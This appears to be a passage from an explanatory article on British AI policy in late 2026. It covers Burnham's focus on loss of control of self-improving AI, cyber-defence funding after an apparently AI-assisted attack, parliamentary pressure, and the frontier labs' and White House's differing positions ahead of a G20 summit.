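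He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The government did not say how much of this would go to the institute.

Burnham also had an immediate domestic reason to act, because a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. He said AI tools appeared to have helped the attackers, although the investigation was continuing. Britain had also recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These events help explain the timing and the money for cyber defence, but an attack on a government department would not normally prompt a warning about self-improving AI.

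### Reactions before the Miami summit

Pressure for stronger rules had been growing in Westminster for months. In September a parliamentary committee wrote to ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. That month Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD calling for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted both national laws and an international convention, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure the convention.

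Some in the government were also sceptical. Enikos reports that Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in his cabinet. He told MPs that it was "unbelievable" how much more important the subject had become since July, and some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp. Politico's analysis lists divisions in the British government among the obstacles to the compact, along with American reservations, China's ambitions and warnings from technology companies.

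The American position had softened slightly by then. In October Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, which is close to part of Burnham's second guardrail. The White House's request in September to withhold models had also shown that it took the danger of hacking seriously. But it had not endorsed Burnham's fear that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, or his belief that countries should agree on rules to prevent it.

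As of 5 December, G20 leaders had not met in Miami. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposals for international standards before the meeting. Burnham plans to hold his own summit in November 2027, but he has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act.

### The labs that shared the fear

Leading American labs were much closer to Burnham's view than the White House was. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, two days before he appeared in front of MPs, and planned to speak to Altman soon afterwards. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

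Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. The labs' warnings met resistance in the White House just as Burnham was repeating similar ones in London.

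In 2026 Burnham made loss of control the main concern of his AI diplomacy, although Trump had publicly rejected the kind of global action it required. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Britain takes its framing from Washington. In 2023 the two governments' concerns had overlapped enough to leave some doubt about which was following the other.

The labs' influence is easier to see. Their heads spoke to Burnham before he gave his warning, and their internal figures supported it. Sunak had similarly met three lab chiefs two weeks before he announced his summit. But the British institute also had its own test results and could question the companies' claims, which no part of the British government could have done in early 2023. Amodei wanted legal powers over the labs, including his own company, but Burnham instead asked the labs to cooperate.

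The access dispute also showed the limits of the concern Amodei shared with British officials. In September he called on governments to "pace the frontier", and that same month Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the government institute best prepared to test it. Anthropic was an American company, and it appears to have done what the White House asked.
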